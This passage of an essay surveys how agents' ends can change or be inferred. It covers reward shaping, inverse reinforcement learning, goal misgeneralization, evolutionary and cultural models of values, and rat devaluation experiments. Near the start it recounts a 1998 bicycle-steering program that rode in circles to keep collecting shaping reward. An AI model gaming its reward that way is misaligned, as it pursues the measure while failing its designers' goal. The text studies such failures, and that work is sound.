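An agent can also get extra reward on the way to its end without acting differently. Designers often add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping, because a program learns slowly if it is rewarded only when it succeeds. Shaping can go badly wrong, as when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program in 1998 for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal, collecting the reward repeatedly.

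Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid this in 1999. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch restate it in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the designer first assigns every state a number Φ, called its potential, which might represent how close the state is to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a whole history these extras cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second, after discounting, subtracts the same amount, and so on down the line. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it does. The best plan is therefore the same with or without the extra reward, in every environment. The circling bicycle would have paid for each metre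 it moved away from the goal, so a full circle would have earned it nothing.

This example of two prospectors ignores discounting for simplicity. One enjoys every day at the claim, and if claims become rare enough he will never leave. The other gets a thrill worth 2 when he arrives at the claim and an equal disappointment when he leaves, but he still finds the days of digging just as unpleasant. The thrill and the disappointment cancel over each round, so he sells his gold however rare claims become. No change in his surroundings would make him behave differently from a man with no feelings about arriving.

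It is hard to say whether the second man has acquired an end. He cares, in a way, about arriving at the claim, but he would never give up anything else for it. Behaviour can reveal an end only if the agent would, in some possible situation, sacrifice something for it. This is probably enough for most questions about drift, because an end that never affects a choice makes no difference to anyone else.

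Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee depends on the extra reward matching the agent's actual progress. If a designer instead gives each action a fixed reward equal to the average progress it makes, that reward is harmless only while the averages hold. Once the environment changes, the agent may still receive the reward for actions that no longer make that progress.

### What several environments can reveal

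Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Cao and colleagues connect it with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in people's economic decisions will shift when government policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. To predict what people will do under a new policy, a forecaster needs to know what they want as well as how they behave now.

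Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour can fail to identify a reward function. The first is that the same preferences can be represented in several ways. Adding a constant to every reward, or measuring rewards in different units, never changes which behaviour is best, so the choice between these versions doesn't matter. They also set aside an agent that is indifferent to everything, because it might do anything. The second reason is that the experiment was uninformative, which a better experiment can fix.

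Their illustration is an agent that always takes a shortest route through a maze to a square x. Some of these routes pass through another square, y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y and choose routes through y when this adds no steps. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the original maze. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's route can show that it does value y. In a further maze, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which shows how much it values y.

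An experimenter with complete control over the environment could measure every reward in a few rounds. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and the worst. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the agent is indifferent show where the state lies between the two. The experimenter can test all states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, about two dozen environments would be enough.

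Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only add or remove walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, the largest error in their best estimate of the squares' values was more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With 25 randomly generated mazes, it was about 0.97. The simulated agent planned perfectly and the experimenters saw its complete plan in every maze, so we should expect much larger errors with a live mouse.

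Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much a single environment leaves open. Their agent usually takes the better action but sometimes a worse one, and the worse an action is, the less often it takes it. This gives the observer more to work with, because the frequencies show how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. Suppose he knows all these frequencies, and knows the environment perfectly. He can still make up any value function v he likes and find a reward function that fits both it and the behaviour:

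f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, λ measures how erratic the agent's choices are, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states the action may lead to.

Counting the unknowns shows why. With three states and two actions in each, there are six rewards to find. In each state the frequencies of the two actions must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only three independent numbers. That leaves three numbers free, one for the value of each state.

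A second environment helps because the same rewards must also explain the agent's choices there. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if every change to the rewards, other than adding a constant, would alter the agent's behaviour in at least one of them. At most one reward function, apart from the constant, fits the behaviour observed in such a pair. They expect most pairs to qualify if the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects. But when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the agent's choices can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, so in practice a slight change of circumstances may reveal very little about them.

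Comparing behaviour under two discount factors can separate reward from value, as comparing behaviour in two environments can. An agent with no concern for the future would act on reward alone and ignore anything that was only a means, while a more patient agent gives value more weight. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also covers this case, along with cases of two or three experts who share a reward function but act in different environments.

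Nobody can set a person's patience at will, but a deadline has a similar effect. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can also identify an unchanging reward function from behaviour over a limited period, if the observer knows what the final state is worth and the agent's actions vary enough. As time runs out, means lose their value, while ends are still rewarding. Mill's miser would be easier to recognise on his last day, if he had no heirs and knew that he was dying, because someone who had wanted money only for what it buys would have no further use for it.

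All these methods assume that the reward function is the same in every environment, but whether a changing environment alters ends is the question at issue. Behaviour can sometimes show that the assumption is false. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the case where no reward function fits the agent's behaviour in both environments. If the agent plans well and knows how both environments work, its ends must then have changed between the two. Finding a reward function that fits both doesn't prove that the ends stayed the same, because a single function could happen to fit behaviour that came from two different ones.

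Returning the agent to its old environment is another useful check. The prospector with b = 1 will go back to selling gold once claims are plentiful again, because his rewards were the same throughout. If his love of digging had instead begun during the shortage, and were strong enough, he would stay at the claim even after claims returned to their old frequency. With M at 20, this would require a b above 1.25. A weaker new love of digging would again not show in his behaviour.

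### Which changes are informative

Many changes of circumstances don't produce a distinguishing environment, one in which agents with different candidate ends would act differently. If claims became more frequent, the prospector who likes digging and the one who hates it would still behave identically, because a quick return to the claim makes selling even more attractive. Only a change that made the end rarer, or the means more rewarding compared with it, could separate the two. (Experimenters who train programs to open chests with keys also rely on a change in scarcity.)

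*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of environment for a program that might learn a proxy goal instead of the true one. An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the true goal, where a number C sets how large the shortfall must be. For the prospector with b = 1, the environment is non-distinguishing when the daily chance is 1/15 and distinguishing when it is 1/30, with a shortfall of about 1.59 per day.

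The definition is designed for people who train programs, and an observer needs a slightly stronger one. Several policies may be equally good for the proxy goal, and an agent that pursues the proxy may happen to pick one that also serves the true goal. Good behaviour in such an environment therefore doesn't prove that the agent has the true goal. To be certain, the observer needs an environment in which no policy is best for both goals.

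Whether a mistaken end survives training also depends on how often the environment distinguishes it from the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues imagine a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose it is elsewhere in 1 maze out of 100, and performance runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. They prove that training that tolerates an error of that size could leave the wrong goal in place, though not that it will. They also prove that the problem goes away if an adversary keeps choosing the training mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. A mouse that ignored the cheese would then keep facing mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

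Ordinary life is more like the first kind of training. If an acquired end is only a slight disadvantage to an agent in its usual surroundings, there is little pressure on the agent to lose it.

### Agents that make mistakes

The identification results all assume that the agent chooses the best action, or errs in a known and random way, but people err in systematic ways that nobody has fully described. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, conclude that an observer cannot infer anything about an agent's ends without some assumption about how the agent errs.

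One formal model divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour, which depends on both. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless.

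A prospector who never stops digging may love digging and plan well. He may instead want nothing and dig because he is built to, or he may hate digging and always do what he hates most. More observations won't decide between these explanations, because each can be extended to fit whatever he does next. Amin and Singh solved a different problem, in which the observer knew how the agent planned and needed only the right environment to observe it in.

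Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account doesn't rule out the explanations that seem absurd, such as indifference and perversity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward function. A description of an indifferent man who just produces this behaviour is about as short as any description that fits. The account that most people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include facts like that.

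The argument about simplicity is weaker than the argument about planners. The length of a description depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages. They also only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, and support this with examples. One could also object that the indifferent planner is a poor explanation because it predicts nothing. It can be fitted to what the prospector does when claims become rarer only after he has done it, whereas an account in terms of wants and competent planning predicts what he will do.

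Prediction can't rule out every rival account, though. If you reverse every reward and also assume a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given, the two reversals cancel, so the reversed account makes the same predictions as the original in every possible environment. It is also almost exactly as simple. This would be disastrous for an assistant trying to help the prospector, since it could not tell what he loves from what he hates. It matters less for the question of drift, because if his rewards changed from one year to the next, the reversed rewards changed too, and both accounts show a change.

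More ordinary errors are the greater threat here. Like the runner with bad knees, the prospector may carry on from habit or because of a mistaken belief. The change could be in his reward function, his planner or his beliefs, and no theorem about environments can establish which.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently do this all the time, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. But their judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so they are not a neutral standard.

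The assumptions can still be modest. For instance, an observer could learn about the runner from the scan and the move to another town only if beliefs follow clear evidence and habits fade without their triggers. Neither assumption follows from the runner's behaviour, but other evidence about people and animals can support both. The devaluation test depends on the similar assumption that an animal is acting from habit if it keeps working for something it no longer wants.

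## Models of selection and cultural transmission

An observer who makes modest assumptions can sometimes tell that an agent's ends have changed, but this doesn't explain how they could change. Selection could replace creatures that have one set of ends with creatures that have another. Individuals could also pick up new ends during their lives, from experience or from one another. Theorists have described both processes, and some have argued that selection would not change ends if agents were far-sighted enough.

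### Why selection would make creatures want the means

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet animals want food and sex for their own sake. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show that a creature that fully understood how the world works would do best if it wanted only descendants. It would eat whenever eating helped it have them. No real creature understands the world that well, and Samuelson and Swinkels argue that appetites make up for the gaps in understanding.

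In their model, a creature makes a single choice, such as whether to eat. If it eats, it survives long enough to reproduce with probability p, and if it doesn't, with probability q. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the creature has only imperfect signs of them. It values success at 1 and eating, for its own sake, at y. If δ is its estimate of p − q, it eats when

y + δ > 0

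When y is zero, food is only a means. When y is positive, the creature will sometimes eat even though it believes that eating slightly lowers its chances.

Creatures with different values of y compete, and the value that leads to success most often takes over. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the winning value satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The left side is the true advantage of eating, averaged over the occasions when the creature is undecided. If the creature's estimates are accurate on those occasions, selection favors a y of zero. If it tends to underrate food on those occasions, selection favors a taste for food that corrects the error.

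In one of their examples, the chance of success without eating is always 1/3, but the creature doesn't know this, and its estimate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It knows the exact chance of success with eating, which also varies uniformly between 0 and 1. The winning taste for food is then y = 1/3. Working through the example shows that a creature with no taste for food succeeds 50% of the time and one with the winning taste about 52.5%. A creature that knew the true figure of 1/3 would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the taste closes a little under half of the gap caused by ignorance.

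Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust tastes more easily than it can supply the missing knowledge. A small mutation can make carrots taste slightly better, but building knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health into a brain would take an enormous number of lucky mutations. Their model represents this limit by having the creature interpret all its signs with the same rule. If the creature faces many kinds of situation, even the best such rule will usually leave errors for tastes to correct.

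The strength of a taste, so, needn't match the importance of its object. An animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship as well. But the urge to blink is nearly irresistible, presumably because people almost never have good evidence that they would be better off not blinking.

A changing environment could therefore alter a population's ends by changing either how useful food is or how badly the creatures misjudge its usefulness. Either change would shift the y that selection favors, and the population would follow over many generations. But each creature in the model keeps the same y for life, so selection alters the population's ends only by changing which creatures make it up. The model also assumes a creature that wants reproductive success from the start and acquires other ends in addition. This assumption doesn't fit animals with no concept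 of reproduction well, though "success" can stand for something more immediate, such as staying alive.

Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why a desire might be stronger when its object is in view. A hunter can learn much about whether today's hunt is dangerous, so his beliefs about hunting deserve some weight. His belief that food will stay plentiful deserves less, because famine can return after many good years. If he strongly liked all steak, he would go on hunts that he rightly thinks too risky. He does better with a moderate liking for steak and a strong dislike of leaving one uneaten in front of him.

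Someone who moves from a quiet village to a street full of restaurants may start eating steak every week and stop when he moves back. On this account, what he wanted always depended partly on whether steak was in front of him, so his ends stayed the same throughout, even though they might seem to have changed twice.

### Rewards that suit a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They looked for the reward function that would lead a learning program to eat the most times over its lifetime, which was their measure of fitness. The obvious candidate is a function that rewards only eating.

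Singh and colleagues' program moved around a 6 by 6 grid with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the program ate it in the step after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. The boxes stayed in place during a program's lifetime but were in different places for different programs, so each program had to learn how to reach them. The team tried 54,000 reward functions and compared their average results over 200 simulated lifetimes.

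The best reward function rewarded eating, but it also rewarded a hungry program for having just opened a box. In terms borrowed from psychology, the program had a taste for play. The advantage of this reward function was clearest when the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Programs that had it opened boxes anyway and learned the way to them, so they were ready when the food arrived. Before then, opening a box led to nothing else that the program was rewarded for, so it was an end in itself by any reasonable test.

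The rewards also had to suit the environment. When food was available from the start, the best function gave a hungry program between 0.1 and 0.2 for opening a box. When food arrived late, the figure was −0.01, against −0.05 for most other hungry states, so opening a box was merely penalized less than the alternatives. Some reward functions favored open boxes too strongly, and their programs kept both boxes open even more of the time but did worse because they neglected to eat.

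A second simulation showed that the best reward function can depend on the learner's own limits. A program searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when it stood on the same square. Each time it ate, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The program planned carefully but assumed that its current view contained all the relevant information, so it kept predicting worms where it had found them before. When it was rewarded only for eating, it ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a program that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward function, which gave most weight to doing things the program had not done recently, it ate 408.7.

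Singh and colleagues note that a program rewarded only for its success could do just as well if it had enough time, a stable world and a good enough learning method. The extra rewards compensate for short lives and faulty assumptions. They differ from the shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, which never change the best plan. A reward for opening boxes must keep affecting behaviour until there is food to find.

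Neither simulation contained an evolving population. The researchers themselves searched for good reward functions, so the results show which ones selection would favour but not whether selection would find them. Ackley and Littman (1992) did simulate evolution in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Their artificial organisms inherited a starting set of behaviours and a way of evaluating situations. This evaluation stayed the same for life and guided how learning changed the behaviours. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one.

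Inherited goals may become less reliable over many generations. They help an organism by guiding what it learns to do. If selection gradually makes the right behaviour innate, an organism with a slightly wrong goal may do nearly as well as its neighbours, so mutations in the goals can accumulate. The population's goals could then drift with little change in behaviour until a new situation required the organisms to learn again.

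These models describe goals as useful for survival or reproduction, but a goal can serve survival without being wanted as a means to it. A bacterium that regulates its acidity, for example, has no belief that this will help it survive. It is easy to confuse being useful for survival with being a means to it. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, call self-persistence an organism's terminal goal, and bodily goals such as a steady temperature instrumental.

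Hamidi and Deacon also raise the possibility that selection works inside a single brain, with patterns of neural activity copying themselves, varying and competing. If some of those patterns represent reward functions, which they might, selection could change an individual's ends within a lifetime as well as a population's over generations. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin.

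### When selection might be indifferent to ends

The usual references for a more optimistic view of selection are Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) and Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013). On this view, far-sighted agents with almost any goal will adopt whatever behaviour succeeds, because success gives them more resources to pursue their goal later. If they all behave alike, selection can't favour one goal over another.

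Suppose one family line wants as many descendants as possible and another wants there to be great music. Each can double its resources every generation by investing everything. The music lovers see that waiting ten generations would let them fund about a thousand times as much music, so they invest everything too. The two lines grow at the same rate and keep equal shares of the total. Selection has changed the music lovers' behavior but not their goal.

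The argument needs at least four premises: the agents are patient, they know what success requires, their goals are secure from one generation to the next, and holding those goals puts them at no disadvantage.

Without patience, the music lovers fall behind. If they spend a tenth of their resources on concerts in each generation, they grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. Their share falls from half to about a quarter in ten generations and to about 0.5 per cent in fifty. Selection would then favour either more patient music lovers or people who like growth for its own sake and so do not need patience.

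A goal that takes resources to hold has the same effect even on patient agents. If the music lovers must use a thousandth of their resources in each generation to maintain an archive and teach their children to appreciate it, they still have about 49% of the total after fifty generations, but only 27% after a thousand. Shulman's title suggests that such a burden is small, but whether it is small enough depends on how long the competition lasts. A goal could also bring advantages, as honesty does when trading partners can inspect it.

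Samuelson and Swinkels, and Singh and colleagues, reject the premise about knowledge. Their results apply equally to the family that wants descendants and the family that wants music, since both have to work out what leads to growth and will make mistakes. Ignorance therefore favours agents with good appetites for things that have tended to bring success, whether they also want fitness itself or something else.

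The premise about secure goals fails if goals change for reasons other than selection. Everitt and colleagues' theorem on goal preservation covers an agent that foresees the change and can prevent it, but parents can't fully control what their children want. A family that has saved for ten generations for the sake of music may well produce children who love saving rather than music. If one in a hundred changed in this way each generation and none changed back, about 40% of the family would have lost interest in music after fifty generations, even without selection.

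Even if all four premises hold, the mixture of ends may change. When two traits do equally well in a finite population whose members die and leave successors, chance changes how common each one is, and one may eventually disappear. A population can therefore lose a goal even when selection does not act against it.

The argument holds for agents who are much more patient and better informed than any known animal, but people meet its premises only in part. It also implies that competition would hide agents' ends. As long as both families invest everything, nobody can tell from their spending which of them wants music. Their ends would show only when the pressure eased and they could spend as they liked.

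### How people come to value a rule

Humans acquire many of their wants from other people, and this can give them ends that lower their own chances of success, as some internalised norms do. For example, someone who returns a lost wallet when nobody is looking gives up money and gets nothing in return.

The economist Herbert Gintis proposed in 2003 that if most of the rules a community teaches benefit those who follow them, a general readiness to internalise rules will spread. Rules that harm their followers can then spread along with it. Suppose a child learns ten rules. Nine of them, about things like hygiene and hard work, each raise the number of children she will have by 2%, and the tenth, about helping strangers, lowers it by 5%. If she internalises all ten, she will have about 13% more children than if she internalises none, so the readiness to internalise is an advantage overall.

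Hitchhiking depends on ignorance, as evolved appetites do, because a child who could tell which rules were good for her would keep those and drop the rest. A changing environment could also undermine it. If enough of the old rules became harmful, children who questioned everything would do better than those who accepted it all.

Punishment can also help turn norms into ends. Where neighbours punish people who don't do their share, a person who wants to contribute anyway avoids the penalties without working out the risk of being caught. In simulations published in 2017, Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson found that a capacity to internalise norms evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders. Reliable punishment also makes internalised norms hard to detect, because people who only fear the penalty will contribute as well until the punishment stops.

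### New conditions and old company

None of these models explains which new ends a person will acquire when society changes. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) proposes a non-mathematical account of this. It distinguishes ends from means as Marklund and colleagues do, and examines only how the reward function changes.

One account holds that people are born with some ends, including food, avoiding pain, company and satisfying curiosity, and learn others in two ways. The first is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral comes to be valued for itself after regularly preceding something good, as animal experiments have shown. People can also learn this way by watching others or hearing stories. The second is imitation, in which a person works out what someone else is pursuing and starts to want it too.

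The structure of society determines which things people experience together. Rigoli and Lennon's main illustration is the medieval French serf. A serf whose lord punished disobedience might come to value obedience in itself, and folk tales could teach a similar lesson to people who had never been punished by a lord. He would also imitate those around him, mostly other serfs. Nobles had more prestige, but he saw them as a different kind of person. Rigoli and Lennon expect the poor to imitate the rich more readily today, because people now see one another more as equals.

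When the structure changes, new experiences create new ends, while imitation tends to preserve the old ones because most people still have them. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that both processes are useful. Treating a reliable sign of food as good in itself saves the effort of tracing its consequences each time, though it becomes a mistake if the sign stops leading to food. Imitation keeps a community from replacing proven ends with untested ones, and it helps people keep cooperating.

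A toy model shows how the balance might work out. Let n be the share of people who have the new end. Each year, experience gives it to a fraction e of those who lack it. A fraction c of everyone also looks at three people chosen at random and adopts whichever end most of them have. The yearly change in n is then roughly

(1 − n)[e − cn(1 − 2n)]

Since n(1 − 2n) is never more than 1/8, everyone eventually adopts the new end if e is greater than c/8. If e is smaller, only a minority ever adopts it. Suppose 40% of people copy each year, which puts the threshold at 5%. If experience converts 6% of the people without the new end each year, everyone eventually adopts it, but if experience converts only 4%, the new end stops spreading at about 14% of the population. Similar changes in the environment can therefore have very different results. Once more than half the population has the new end, copying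 helps it spread, and it would survive even if the experiences that created it stopped. Rigoli and Lennon use this to explain why taboos and rituals persist with no obvious function, especially when they are not too demanding.

Both the toy model and the theory assume that people copy ends, but people can see only one another's behaviour. Rigoli and Lennon give the example of someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut. She may have come to like the haircut itself, in which case she has acquired a new end, or she may see it as a way to win admiration, in which case she has only learned a new means to an old end. We can't tell which from the copying alone. We would learn more by seeing whether she kept the haircut after it went out of fashion, or during a year alone, though she might also keep it out of habit.

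Following a practice without understanding it isn't evidence of valuing it as an end, either. Derex and colleagues had successive groups pass on techniques for solving a problem. The techniques improved, but the participants' understanding of why they worked remained poor. Rigoli and Lennon point out that the participants may have wanted only to do well at the task and correctly believed that the techniques helped. People can use something purely as a means without knowing how it works, as most do with aspirin.

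The same caution applies to their historical examples. They cite historians who argue that the Black Death, by killing about a third of Europe's population, gave the surviving peasants more bargaining power, and that the peasants then came to want freedom. The revolts that followed are supposed to be evidence of this. But peasants may have wanted freedom just as much before the plague and had no hope of getting it. People whose ends stayed constant would also demand more once greater bargaining power improved their chances of success.

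Rigoli and Lennon are more tentative about the Industrial Revolution. They speculate that a few English textile employers came to value innovation through experience, while most kept to the guilds' values of tradition and regulation by imitating one another. Here too, the employers who adopted machines might simply have wanted profit, and those who resisted might have feared losing it. The theory describes plausible ways for ends to change, but these cases don't show that ends changed.

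### Hanson's cultural drift

In Rigoli and Lennon's theory, value change is mostly adaptive, because people come to value as ends the things that bring them food, safety and company under the new conditions. The economist Robin Hanson is much less optimistic about value change over the last few centuries. He uses "cultural drift" to mean changes in a culture's values that selection no longer keeps in check, a narrower idea than value drift.

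In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson describes people as rational planners up to a certain level, above which they copy their culture. A traveler looks for the best route, but she inherits from her culture the standards that make a route good. He thinks modern people have raised this level. They are less willing to follow a ritual without a reason and more willing to adopt abstract ideals. This makes sense in a fast-changing world, because specific instructions go out of date.

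Abstract goals are harder to copy accurately than visible practices. A child can see how her parents perform a ritual, but she has to infer their idea of fairness from what they do, and her brother may infer something slightly different. If everyone learned from many independent examples, these errors might cancel out. Hanson argues that they often don't, because people take their values from the same few films, songs and historical events.

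In *Beware Shared Basic Value Changes*, Hanson also argues that a society's highest and most widely shared goals should change most slowly, because people have the least evidence about them. He compares these goals to those of an army. Soldiers fire many shots and fight many engagements, so an army can quickly learn to do these things better, but it fights few wars. Similarly, people have plenty of evidence about how to host a party, less about how to plan a life, and very little about which goals serve a whole community over generations. Hanson sees the highest shared goals changing fast, mainly because the new values feel morally right, and concludes that most of the changes are probably maladaptive.

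In his view, selection among whole cultures used to correct such mistakes but has become much weaker. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk in which he gave two reasons: there are far fewer separate cultures than a few centuries ago, and famine and war destroy fewer of them. He interprets falling birth rates as a result of this weaker selection, and suggests that groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every twenty years, could eventually dominate.

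One reader of *Beware Shared Basic Value Changes* objected that technology and wealth make rapid change in values necessary. A medieval peasant's contempt for book learning, for example, would leave him unemployable today. This is a good reply to the claim that recent changes track nothing in the environment, and it fits Rigoli and Lennon's theory, but it doesn't show that technology and wealth made every recent change necessary. Many changes in moral opinion are less obviously connected to them than literacy is to modern work.

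Hanson's argument from evidence also treats a community's highest goals as if they were means. Evidence about consequences can show that a goal is bad for a culture's survival, but that gives its members a reason to drop the goal only if they care more about survival. Some of his examples, such as deterring enemies, probably are means. Many people want others, such as ending racism, for their own sake, and might go on wanting them even if the birth rate fell.

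The summary of Hanson's talk raises a similar problem with his alarm. If a culture with few children gives way to one with many, selection is working as it always has. Hanson says he wants people to see culture from the outside, but the losses he fears, such as less innovation and a less liberal world, are losses by the standards of the culture that would disappear. Another reader asked whether anyone would be better off if values had stopped changing in 1500. Much of what people now regard as progress would have horrified someone living then, which suggests each generation will tend to see later changes as decay.

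These objections do not refute Hanson's factual claim that selection among cultures is now too weak to correct errors in copying values. Testing it would require separating copying errors from responses to new conditions. If random errors were the main cause of changes in values, isolated communities facing similar conditions should drift in different directions. Similar changes in all of them would suggest that the conditions were responsible. Modern societies are poorly suited to this test because they share many influences, such as films, which could by accident push them all in the same direction.

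If the Amish came to dominate the population by having more children, as some predict, its average values would change greatly even though no adult had changed her mind. That outcome would depend on cultural transmission as much as on birth rates, since enough of the children would have to keep their parents' values.

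## Laboratory experiments with animals and people

Rigoli and Lennon's theory of cultural change relies partly on conditioned reinforcement, which experimenters can test far more strictly in rats than historians can in past societies. Experimenters control everything a rat learns about a neutral stimulus, such as a light that comes before food, and can later make the food unappealing to see whether the rat still wants the light.

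### The devaluation test

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed the standard method around 1980. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unwanted while the lever is out of reach, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it eats them. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses, which no longer deliver pellets.

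Withholding the food in the last stage is essential, because if presses still produced pellets, the rat would taste them and learn then that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Without pellets, it has to rely on what it already knows. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that devaluation should reduce pressing only if the rat knows that the lever produces pellets and can judge the pellets by its present needs. A good comparison group receives both the pellets and the lithium chloride, but far apart in time, so these rats feel just as ill without coming to dislike the food.

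Adams published the best-known result in 1982. As Smith and Graybiel (2014) describe it in *Investigating habits*, some rats stopped training soon after learning to press a lever for food, while others trained for much longer. After the food had been paired with lithium chloride, the rats with short training pressed less, but those with long training kept pressing for food they now had reason to avoid.

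Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Once the mice had learned the task, one group spent two days on the final training schedule and the other spent seven. Before each test the mice drank freely for 45 minutes, one day the flavour they had worked for and another day the other flavour. They were full both times but had tired of the flavour they had worked for only once. The mice with less training pressed less after drinking that flavour, while those with more training pressed about equally on both days.

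The animals with short training pressed less once pressing led to nothing they wanted, so for them it was evidently a means. Most researchers conclude that for the other animals pressing had become a habit. The number of presses is also compatible with those animals having come to want the pressing for itself, much as Mill's miser came to want money, and with some other explanations.

### What else could keep a rat pressing

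Manusky and colleagues also reversed the rule. A drink now arrived after 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait. A mouse that wanted the drink should have left the lever alone, but the mice with more training pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks.

This makes it hard to see their pressing as a sensible means to the drink, but it doesn't separate habit from a love of pressing, since a mouse that loved pressing would also give up drinks for it. Better evidence for habit came when the team suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that earlier studies had linked to habits. Mice with long training then responded to the devaluation and to the reversed rule. They could evidently still take account of what pressing led to, but something that depended on the striatum had been interfering. That seems more like a habit than a desire, although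 the striatum could have stored the desire as well.

Animals sometimes stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes a classic experiment in which rats learned two actions, each earning a different food. After extensive training, pairing one food with a toxin still made the rats work less for that food in particular. Habits seem to form more readily when the rat has only one action to perform, and when food becomes available after varying lengths of time, so that responding faster earns little extra.

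Rats can also ignore devaluation after very little training. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training. Only the 8-day group responded to the devaluation. Two days seems too short to form a fixed habit, so the rats in the 2-day group may not yet have learned exactly which food the lever produced.

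Eder and Dignath raise the simpler doubt that the food may never have become fully unwanted. A rat learns to dislike a food by eating it and then feeling ill. Once it starts refusing the food, this learning stops, and some of the old liking may remain. A rat that presses a little for food it still slightly likes is neither acting from habit nor showing a new end.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats kept pressing a lever after their food had been devalued by pairing it with lithium chloride, but visited the food tray less often than rats whose food had not been devalued. This suggests that they wanted the food less than before, even though they kept pressing the lever.

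A rat may also not know what the food is now worth to it. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) recounts an experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let one group eat until it was full and tested both groups while the lever produced no food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They had eaten this food only when hungry, and hadn't discovered that it was worth little to them when full. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

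These rats, like the runner who doubts his doctor, were acting on out-of-date information. In *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020) studied rats that had become attracted to a lever because it signalled food. After the food was devalued, whether the rats lost interest in the lever depended on where the devaluation had taken place. A rat that fell ill after eating the food in one place may not expect it to be bad in another.

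### A new lever that produces only a light

While a rat is doing what it was trained to do, habit is hard to rule out as the explanation. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving the rat something new to do.

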